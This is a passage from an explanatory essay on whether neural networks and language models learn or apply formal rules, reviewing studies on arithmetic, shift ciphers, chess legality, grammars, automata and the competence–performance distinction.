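A capability in this sense is weaker than tacit knowledge. A lookup table that stored the answer to every input up to some length would have the capability on those inputs, because it would reliably succeed on them, even though its answers have no common cause. That may be all that matters to someone deciding whether a program is safe to use on those inputs, but it isn't enough to predict what the program will do on others.

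### Which errors can we excuse?

From a network's outputs alone, we can't justify calling its wrong sums lapses in performance, though Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance lets us excuse people's mistakes that way.

Tacit knowledge could provide the justification. If one component of the network adds correctly but another, which has memorized common sums, sometimes overrides it, then it makes sense to say that the network can add but something interferes. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* contrasts this kind of picture with a more standard one.

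This 1990 paper reports the standard view, from Paul Smolensky, that the rules describe an idealized part of what a network does and that the network has neither explicit nor tacit knowledge of them. On the "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the rules. If Smolensky's view is right about a particular network, its correct and incorrect sums have the same source, and we have no good reason to excuse the incorrect ones. We would have to examine the network's internals to find out which view is right.

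We can ask whether an error goes away when we change something other than the network's grasp of the rule. Suppose a chess network gives illegal moves a total probability of 0.001 on every turn. A program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities will play an illegal move in about 4% of 40-move games. If it always picks the most likely move instead, and that move is always legal, the errors disappear, so we can blame them on how the program chose its moves. An illegal move that the network ranks first and repeats whenever the same position arises is much harder to excuse. We also can't excuse the moves that ignored a check in Marosi and Antal's experiment, because they came from a specific gap in what the network had learned, which changing how it picks moves would not fill.

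### Fair comparisons

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argues that when people and machines perform differently on a test, the test itself may be the cause. Image classifiers confidently label some images that look meaningless to people. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can call the image meaningless. When experimenters made people choose from the machine's labels, the people picked the machine's answer more often than chance. Firestone recommends testing people and machines under similar constraints before concluding what either lacks.

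To test whether a language model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, we can ask it which of two sentences is better English or check which one it gives the higher probability. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models*, compared these methods and found that the models generally did worse when asked. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. A wrong answer to a question about a grammatical rule is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the rule. Hu and Levy tested much older models, so the gap may be smaller now, but this is hard to check because many companies don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities.

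In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) found an unfair comparison in research on nested sentences. In "The dogs that the boy near the trees chases bark", "chases" has to agree with "boy" and "bark" with "dogs". Earlier experiments had found that people handled such sentences better than language models, which did worse than chance on some of the hardest ones. But only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with less content than the human training, it did better than the people had and also handled deeper nesting than they had been tested on. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

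The prompt may have taught the model the rule, but the training could have taught the people too, so this possibility doesn't restore the original conclusion. It does show that we have to be careful with excuses. If we allow any amount of help, we could credit a system with knowledge that it gets from the help. With a prompt that explains when castling is legal, we can test whether a network can use the rule, but not whether it already knew it.

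Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to networks. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, points out that networks learn from what people say and write, which is performance, while linguists want to explain competence. He argues that the two can differ by any amount, not just by some noise as many researchers assume, so a network that imitates performance perfectly may tell us little about competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks it is too early to dismiss networks on these grounds, because researchers can control what a network learns from and intervene on its internal workings. Millière and Charles Rathkopf also warn against two biases in favour of humans: overlooking outside factors that stop a competent model from performing well, and denying that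 a model is competent merely because it works differently from us.

Dupre's argument is about whether networks can explain human language, and it is weaker when applied to whether a network knows a formal domain. We don't have to infer the rules of addition from what people write, because we already have them. But the gap between competence and performance can still affect the training data. Records of chess games contain almost no illegal moves, but ordinary text contains plenty of wrong sums. A language model that can add may still give a common wrong answer some probability, because it correctly predicts that people sometimes write it.

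## How does learning from a distribution differ from knowing the rules?

Under the rules of addition, a wrong sum is wrong however often people write it, and all correct sums are equally correct. A language model ranks strings by probability, so it can rank a common mistake above a rare correct answer. Often, no probability threshold will accept every correct sum and reject every wrong one.

### Where to put the threshold

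The earlier network, which has almost learned the language of binary strings with an even number of 1s, gives the incorrect string 1 a probability of 0.0004. This is higher than the probability it gives the correct string 11111111 or any other incorrect string.

If we accept only strings with a probability above 0.0004, we reject every incorrect string. But we also reject almost the whole language, because only 135 correct strings pass. They include all the correct strings of up to six symbols, 63 of the 64 with seven, 8 of the 128 with eight, and none longer. With a lower threshold, we would accept more correct strings but also some incorrect ones.

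Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that, in any language without a maximum string length, a model that gives an incorrect string a probability above zero makes it more probable than infinitely many correct strings. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so only a finite number of strings can be as probable as the incorrect one. For example, at most 2,500 strings can have a probability of 0.0004 or more.

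Correcting for length doesn't solve the problem in natural language, because the probability of a sentence also depends on what it says. Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is the message that someone wants to express and $g$ records whether they express it grammatically. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. For example, the older model GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

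Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five datasets and used language models to score them in five ways, some of which adjusted for length or for how common the words were. They measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%, and no score did better than 75%. When they compared sentences in matched pairs, which differ in grammar but have nearly the same meaning, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. Matching is better justified in theory, but its results here were only slightly better than those of the best of the five scores.

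Setting a threshold on the probability of each next symbol avoids the problem with length, and it works for the even-count network. But it gives the right verdicts only if every symbol is reasonably likely whenever the rules allow it, and many legal moves in chess are unlikely.

### Legal moves that nobody plays

Suppose a chess player could move their queen to a square where a pawn would capture it, and get nothing in return. That move is legal but terrible, while moving the queen like a knight is illegal. Experts might play neither move in a million games that reach this position. A network that matched the experts' choices perfectly would give both moves a probability of zero.

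The training penalty treats the two moves alike. The part of the average penalty that a network can remove by learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities $p$ and the network's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A move that never occurs in the data has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. It affects the penalty only by taking probability away from the moves that experts play. Assigning 0.001 to the blunder therefore adds the same penalty as assigning 0.001 to the illegal move, so next-move training can't teach the difference between bad and illegal moves from this position alone.

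The penalty for breaking a rule can also be much smaller than the penalty for getting the frequencies of allowed symbols wrong. After an odd number of 1s, the even-count network gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the string, which the rule forbids. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.001. Suppose that after an even number of 1s it gave 0.5 to the digit 0 and 0.3 to the digit 1, when the true probability of each is 0.4. This would break no rule, because both digits are allowed, but the KL divergence would be about 0.026, or 26 times as large.

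Other positions contain information about the rules. In expert games, queens often move along ranks, files and diagonals and never move like knights. A network could learn how queens move and use this to narrow down its predictions. But its probability for each move would then depend on both legality and quality, so it could give a blunder a very low probability even if it had learned that the move is legal.

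One solution is to train on games of random legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, each has a probability of about 0.03, and a threshold of 0.01 separates them from illegal moves. Another is to adapt the matched pairs that linguists use. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces, but in one the king may have moved and returned to its starting square, which makes castling illegal. Judging by the board alone, castling would be about equally attractive in both games. If the network gave castling a reasonable probability in the game where it is legal and almost none in the other, that would be good evidence that it was sensitive to the rule.

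### How much data does a rule need?

Some rules may come up too rarely for a network to learn them, even when the data distinguish allowed moves from forbidden ones. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate randomly generated finite-state transducers, automata that write output symbols as they read. The networks tended to learn a transducer either completely or not at all. They could generally learn one if at least about 400 training examples used each transition between states.

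This finding means that the number of examples of the rarest transition matters more than the total amount of data. If only one string in 10,000 uses a transition, it takes about 4 million strings to provide 400 examples of it. But 400 is only a rough guide for one experimental setup. Valvoda and colleagues found that SCAN, a well-known hand-made dataset of simple commands, didn't fit the pattern.

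Borenstein and colleagues (2024) studied which properties of a probabilistic automaton, one whose transitions have probabilities, make it hard to learn. They trained transformers and recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, on samples from many random automata. The average length of the strings and the automaton's rank predicted difficulty for both kinds of network. The rank is roughly the number of independent patterns that the automaton's next-symbol probabilities combine.

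Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, object that comparisons of this kind confuse several causes. They describe an automaton that produces two types of string. Strings of the first type consist only of *a*'s and should be easy for transformers to learn. Strings of the second type begin with *b* and contain an odd number of *b*'s, and should be hard. If we make the second type rarer and a network does worse on it, the cause could be the smaller number of examples, the resulting change in average string length, or the difficulty of the second type itself.

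They therefore developed a way to control exactly how many times a chosen event, such as a particular transition, happens in the training strings, without changing the automaton. They applied it to random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. With ordinary sampling, networks seemed to get worse at predicting a symbol as it became more common, up to about 250 occurrences, and to improve only after that. When the experimenters set the number of occurrences, more examples led to better predictions at low counts too. The first result was misleading because the automata that rarely produced a given symbol were easier to learn.

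Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that as strings with an odd number of *b*'s became more common in training, a transformer's error levelled off, while a recurrent network's error fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. They tested only one size of each network, on samples of at most 2,000 strings, so we can't conclude that transformers in general would level off at the same point.

Size matters a great deal for rare tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and each of its features $j$ contributes an amount $\lambda_{k,j}$ to solving it. A network with room for $N$ features ends up with the $N$ that have the highest utility,

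$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the 0.05 of the rare task's most useful feature. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data.

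In experiments by Huang and colleagues, small networks briefly learned something from each batch of rare examples but lost it while training on common ones. Larger networks retained more between batches. The researchers then added new tasks at chosen frequencies to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. So if a small network fails to learn a rare rule, we can't infer that the data were insufficient or that a larger network would fail too.

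### One rule, 25 ciphers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". There are 25 possible shifts, and anyone who understands the procedure can apply all of them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences with each shift. They always told it which shift to use and gave it an example.

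GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. It decoded fewer than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. The three shifts it could handle are the three most common in a large sample of web text. For one sentence with a shift of 2, the correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", and GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

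Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Less common version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

(The common formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) For comparison, web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in one order and 80% in the other.

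The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of unlikely ones, which consisted of words in a scrambled order. Bayes' rule suggests why:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

If a model decoded perfectly, only one answer would fit the encoded text, and it wouldn't matter how common that answer was. But if its decoding is uncertain, a common wrong answer can be more probable than a rarer right one. For example, if the right answer fits the encoded text 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common, the wrong answer is five times as probable.

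These experiments measured how common tasks are in web text but didn't vary it, so the warning about confused causes also applies to them. But a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so it is hard to see what besides frequency would explain the result for a shift of 2. On Davies's account, tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single component that is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. GPT-4's results suggest that, when it answered directly, it had separate abilities for a few familiar shifts and no usable general rule.

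### Does the effect persist in reasoning models?

GPT-4 answered these questions directly, but newer models first work through a problem in a long written chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did about as well on the rare versions of the tasks as on the common ones. For example, it scored 100% at joining first letters and 99.9% at joining second letters.

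The effect came back when the tasks were harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the decoded sentence was unusual. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the answer was. Sometimes, as with second letters, it was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task but used far more text to reason about the rare one.

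Explicit procedures also help most where models have had little training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that adds a general strategy for the task to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method improved accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones, possibly because the strategy included what to do at the end of the alphabet.

Many of the original tests are now too easy to show whether frequency still matters. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30, the more common number in text, when there were 29. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six newer models a letter-counting task. Their accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The study didn't compare common and rare answers, but a model that makes no mistakes can't be more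 accurate on one than the other.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a harder test, with 80 programming problems to solve in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages, even with documentation in the prompt. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 Python projects, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 86 for Befunge-98, two of the obscure languages.

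Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the designers of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Scores also don't rise with the number of projects. GPT-5.4's best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98 but 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects. To isolate the effect of frequency, we would need languages that are equally difficult but differ in how often they appear in the training data.

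The low scores also depended on how the models had to work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 then solved an average of 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages. In Brainfuck it solved 79 of the 80, often by writing a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When it had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved only 29.

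To write a working generator, GPT-5.4 must have had a usable grasp of how Brainfuck works, at least after testing its programs. It probably struggled to write Brainfuck directly largely because it had to keep track of memory cells and positions through thousands of symbols, which a Python program can do automatically. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't learned the rules, but it shows that its reliability depended on being able to work in a familiar language.

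### Are people any different?

Wei (2026) notes in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* that a compiler, a program that translates code by fixed rules, can handle sentences of any depth without training examples. If knowing a rule required handling rare cases as easily as common ones, as a compiler does, people wouldn't count as knowing rules. Most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and we find familiar sums easier than unfamiliar ones.

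There is some evidence that familiar wording also helps people reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) analysed people's accuracy on everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy was about half a percentage point higher when a question's three-word sequences were one standard deviation more common, and about 0.9 points lower when its wording was one standard deviation less predictable for GPT-2. These effects are very small compared with GPT-4's drop from 82% to 2%. They are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the analysis seems to count each human score 42 times, once for every model in the comparison. Everyday reasoning also isn't a formal domain, so the study is weak evidence about how people would do on ciphers.

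The reply still works against anyone who treats every frequency effect as proof that a system lacks the rule. A better test is whether the effect disappears when the system has enough time and somewhere to write. People who understand shift ciphers might take longer with an unfamiliar shift, but with a pencil and a printed alphabet they should get nearly all the letters right, even if the message makes no sense. o1's results on second-letter acronyms look similar, since it needed more steps but was just as accurate. Its cipher results don't fit this pattern, because even after reasoning it got more than half of the least probable sentences wrong.

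GPT-4's mistakes also look more like guesses from partial information than slips in applying the rule. A person who miscounts usually gets a letter wrong and produces a misspelled word, whereas GPT-4 often produced a different sentence made of real words. This isn't conclusive, because people also read what they expect to see, such as when they proofread their own writing.

To compare people and networks fairly, we could invent a cipher that neither has seen and control how often each shift appears in training, leaving some shifts out entirely. Given enough time, learners who had acquired the general rule should be able to use the omitted shifts accurately, even if more slowly, while learners who had acquired a separate habit for each practised shift should still fail.

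## What changes when a model is given the rules?

GPT-4 failed on most shift ciphers even though the prompt named the shift and included an example. Other researchers have written out an entire rule in the prompt and asked a model to follow it. The model then doesn't have to infer the rule from its training data, so a failure must have some other cause.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why a statement of a rule can't be enough for a reasoner to apply it. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion. It seems to need another statement,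 that the conclusion follows from the first three, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to act on a rule instead of adding it to the list of premises. A rule in a prompt is likewise only more text, and the network's weights determine what happens next.

So a model may have a correct statement of a rule but be unable to apply it, like the models that defined a concept and then misapplied it. It may also apply the rule once, or to a small case, but not reliably to larger cases.

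### Adding by a supplied rule

Barman and colleagues gave models a complete procedure for adding two numbers. Each step adds the last digits of both numbers and the carry, puts the last digit of the result at the front of the answer, updates the carry, and deletes the last digits of the two numbers. When nothing is left of either number, a remaining carry of 1 goes at the front of the answer. For 68 + 57, the procedure runs as follows:

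| | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68 | 57 | 0 | |
| After step 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Result | | | | 125 |

The models had to write out every step and then the sum, so the researchers could check both. The researchers used 100 problems of each length. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%.

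The written steps show errors that the sums don't. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. (A sentence in the appendix reports no correct sequences even under looser scoring, which can't be right if strict scoring finds 24.) Across all lengths, the model deleted the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time but got only 49.4% of the carries right, about what it would have scored by always writing 0. For 55900 + 40560, it added a 0 to the answer at every step. Those steps would have returned 100000, but the model gave the correct sum, 96460.

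Qwen3-32B evidently had another way of adding and mostly used it. The supplied rule still seems to have helped with long sums. Without it, the model got only 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked for the sum alone, and 14% when asked for ordinary step-by-step working. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep track of the right digits. The other models almost always did better without the rule.

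### Using a formula on new numbers

The same researchers also tested whether a model could use a formula it had written itself. They paired each of 214 grade-school word problems with a new problem that has the same structure. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each, so her income is $(a-b-c)d$. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for two kinds of test, and sells the rest for \$17 each. A model first wrote a formula for Janet's problem and then had to apply it to the laboratory's.

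Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems correctly when answering directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, so the direct scores alone would not have shown most of the difference between them.

A model can fail this test by writing a wrong formula or by miscalculating with a right one. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and got the right answer from 181 of them, but from only 90 when the quantities had up to 13 digits. On those large numbers, it scored 43.5% using its formulas and 45.3% solving the problems directly with the same labelled quantities, so the drop seems to come from harder arithmetic and not from any special difficulty with formulas.

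A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly without properly applying the rule it was given. Barman and colleagues wrote 500 yes-or-no geometry problems that stated the criterion to use, such as the equation that every point on a sphere satisfies. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound calculation for only 17.6%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 66.2% and 64.8%, so its correct answers were much better evidence that it had applied the criterion.

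### Grammars in the prompt

With a large grammar, a model has to find the relevant rules as well as apply them. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 200 random context-free grammars, which had two kinds of rules and up to 500 of each. Given a grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, the models had to decide whether the string belonged to the language. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with 70.4%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 59.2%. Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

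Standard methods need work proportional to $G\ell^3$, where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ is the length of the string, so doubling the length takes eight times the work. But beyond a certain length, the models wrote less as the strings got longer, although they had used only about a tenth of the text they were allowed. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, switched from deriving strings to guessing from superficial features. One rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the evidence that they also began to guess is indirect, but they cut their reasoning short in the same way.

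On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a model that gives up on long strings hasn't tried, so its wrong answers don't show that it couldn't apply the rules if it tried. But a user who needs an answer about a long string is no better off than if the model had tried and failed.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) asked models to translate between two invented languages using a grammar that pairs their rules and words. GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules. The most common errors were wrong words, invented words and words left untranslated.

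Changing the word order made very little difference to GPT-5's performance. It did about as well when the new language put the object first and the subject last, an order that fewer than 1% of the world's languages use. It seems to have applied an unfamiliar syntax rule easily and had more trouble looking things up in a long list. But a familiar writing system still helped. The model did worse in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, and worse still in Hebrew.

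### Building an automaton

A regular expression is a short formula that describes a language exactly. For example, $(0+10^*1)^*$ describes the binary strings with an even number of 1s. The plus sign means "or" and the star means any number of repetitions, so every string is a series of blocks, each either a 0 or a pair of 1s with any number of 0s between them. Textbooks give mechanical methods for turning such a formula into a finite automaton.

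Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models could do this. All three models answered all 50 questions about the theory of automata correctly. The researchers then set 90 problems with solutions available online and 180 new ones, of which they wrote 60 by hand and produced 120 by generating random automata and working out their regular expressions.

| Problems and instructions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
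|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 84.2% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| New problems | 20.7% | 29.3% | 59.1% |
| New problems, reasoning step by step | 16.7% | 23.3% | 51.9% |
| New problems, trying four standard methods | 24.1% | 54.0% | Often ran out of time |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models' success on published problems is mostly memorization, but the table doesn't establish this because the new problems were also harder. The published problems include standard exercises such as "ends with *ab*". The researchers rated 41% of the new ones as hard, a category for deeply nested expressions and automata with at least 13 states. To separate the effects of memorization and difficulty, they would have to compare published and new problems of equal difficulty.

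The mistakes are good evidence of a gap between stating a rule and applying it. One model correctly described a language as the strings ending in *ab* and then built an automaton for those ending in *ba*. The expression $a^*(a+b)(a+b)^*a$ describes the strings of at least two symbols that end in *a*. A model read it as every string ending in *a*, which wrongly includes *a* itself, though models could handle each part of the expression separately. Models also received hints in three stages, beginning with strings that their automaton misclassified and ending with the exact error. The hints fixed most of the easy problems, but 39% to 54% of the difficult ones remained unsolved, depending on the model.

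### Rules that conflict with habit

When a supplied rule gives the same answers as a familiar method, as in Qwen3-32B's sums, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. We can find out by changing the rule so that the answers differ. For example, if the supplied procedure for addition ignored every carry, a model that followed it would answer 15 to 68 + 57, while one that used ordinary addition would answer 125.

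In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to models in English, gave no examples, and collected 50 responses to each task from every model. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as *qw*, but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's median response, these pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs. When the prompt instead described the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 56.6%. Both prompts contained the list, so the model wasn't just repeating unusual text from its prompt.

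A harder task was to translate between two invented systems under about 15 constraints. For instance, the ending *-qw* marked the past tense in one system and the future in the other. The open model Qwen3 sometimes produced exactly the right translation in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Another version of the task replaced most letters with digits and punctuation. On that version, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next best was GPT-4o, with 0.06, so Qwen3 did far worse without thinking.

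Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to refute the claim that language models only reuse superficial patterns in text, and a few clear successes are enough to do that. These successes show that a rule given to a model can override its strong habits, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

### Do reasoning, code and stronger models close the gap?

Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode for the addition and formula experiments, so those results may understate what the models can do. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of single calculations right, but only 27.5% of problems that combined up to five operations, when it had to answer immediately. With the same numbered instructions and a request for every intermediate result, it scored 97.2%.

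We should expect even a system that has the rule to do worse on longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, so all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look as if the system has suddenly learned the rule. In practice, accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over a long task.

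Small per-digit errors could explain most of Qwen3-32B's drop in accuracy on longer sums. Its 90% accuracy on five-digit sums corresponds to about 97.9% per digit. At that rate, it would get 48% of 35-digit sums right, not far above the actual 39%. But occasional slips in following the rule can't explain getting half of the carries wrong.

Long written reasoning doesn't always help. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures in which each step combined earlier results. The models could write tens of thousands of words of reasoning, but their average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Some of this decline has little to do with following steps, because the researchers deliberately kept divisions by zero and infinite results. A procedure that starts with 2 and 3 and keeps multiplying its last two results would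 exceed the largest number standard computer arithmetic can store by the fourteenth step.

The open model gpt-oss-120b lost more than 55 percentage points in that study, but it did much better on a longer procedure when tools did the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had it carry out MD5, a standard method for turning a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to copy four numbers correctly from one call to the next. Running on one company's servers, it gave the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer. Another 71 runs produced none, some of them because the researchers had aborted them during development. Even 21 successes in 105 runs would correspond to about 99.2% accuracy per step. Success collapsed when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its view. In seven of the failed runs, the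 model skipped the same eight rounds, going from round 39 to round 48.

If a model can write a program, it doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, reported that models given the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. But in preliminary tests for *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), similar models wrote correct programs for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. The models may have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, but they still wrote down the correct procedure in a form that a computer could run. Standard programs also exist for adding long numbers, checking strings against a grammar and building automata, so a current model with access to code should be able to avoid most of the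 errors in those experiments.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues more broadly that such failures reflect bad prompts rather than limits on what the models can compute. It proves that language models can in principle simulate any computer program as they generate text. But the proof also covers untrained networks with random weights. If this ability were enough to know a rule, an untrained network would know every formal domain.

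Better models and tools have raised scores. *The Endless Exam* (2026) reports that access to code and the web improved the results of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on problems that ask for mathematical constructions, though these problems don't test whether a model follows a supplied rule. The experiments with grammars, automata and long sums used older or smaller models, so their failure rates probably don't apply to the strongest current models.

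The gap between stating a rule and acting on it has lasted longer. In early 2026, no model that *CL-bench* (2026) tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved more than 30% of tasks that depended on new material in the prompt. Many of these tasks, however, come from areas such as law and management, where the rules are less exact. More recently, GPT-6 Astra failed many of ICLWorld's computer tasks even though it nearly always identified their rules correctly. Some of those runs may have failed because the tasks were difficult in other ways.

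## How is recovery of the rules measured from outputs?

A network trained only on chess moves can't be asked to state a rule or to follow a new one, so researchers have to judge it by the moves it predicts. They usually use the legal-next-move test, in which they show the network the beginnings of many games and count how often the move it ranks first is legal. Good networks score above 99%, which suggests but does not prove that they have almost recovered the rules.

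*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having recovered the rules (its "world model" is right) if it allows exactly the sequences that the rules allow. This happens if and only if the network allows exactly the right next moves after every valid sequence. But almost perfect accuracy on next moves doesn't show that a network has recovered the rules, because a system can achieve it with no information about the state at all.

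Their example is cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds up to 1,000. They continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. The state is the number of discs in each column. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

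$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

Every move is legal in these states, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random is certain to make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

### Telling two states apart

The program escapes detection because most pairs of boards allow the same next moves, and only a longer sequence of moves can tell them apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, makes this precise. Call two strings $x$ and $y$ equivalent if, for every continuation $z$, the strings $xz$ and $yz$ are either both in the language or both outside it. The theorem is that a finite automaton can recognize a language if and only if this equivalence divides strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class.

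The language of binary strings with an even number of 1s has two classes. The strings 1 and 10 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not, because 11 is in the language and 1 isn't. In the language of strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, the strings *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on all belong to different classes, since adding *bb* completes *aa* but none of the others. This language therefore has infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can recognize it.

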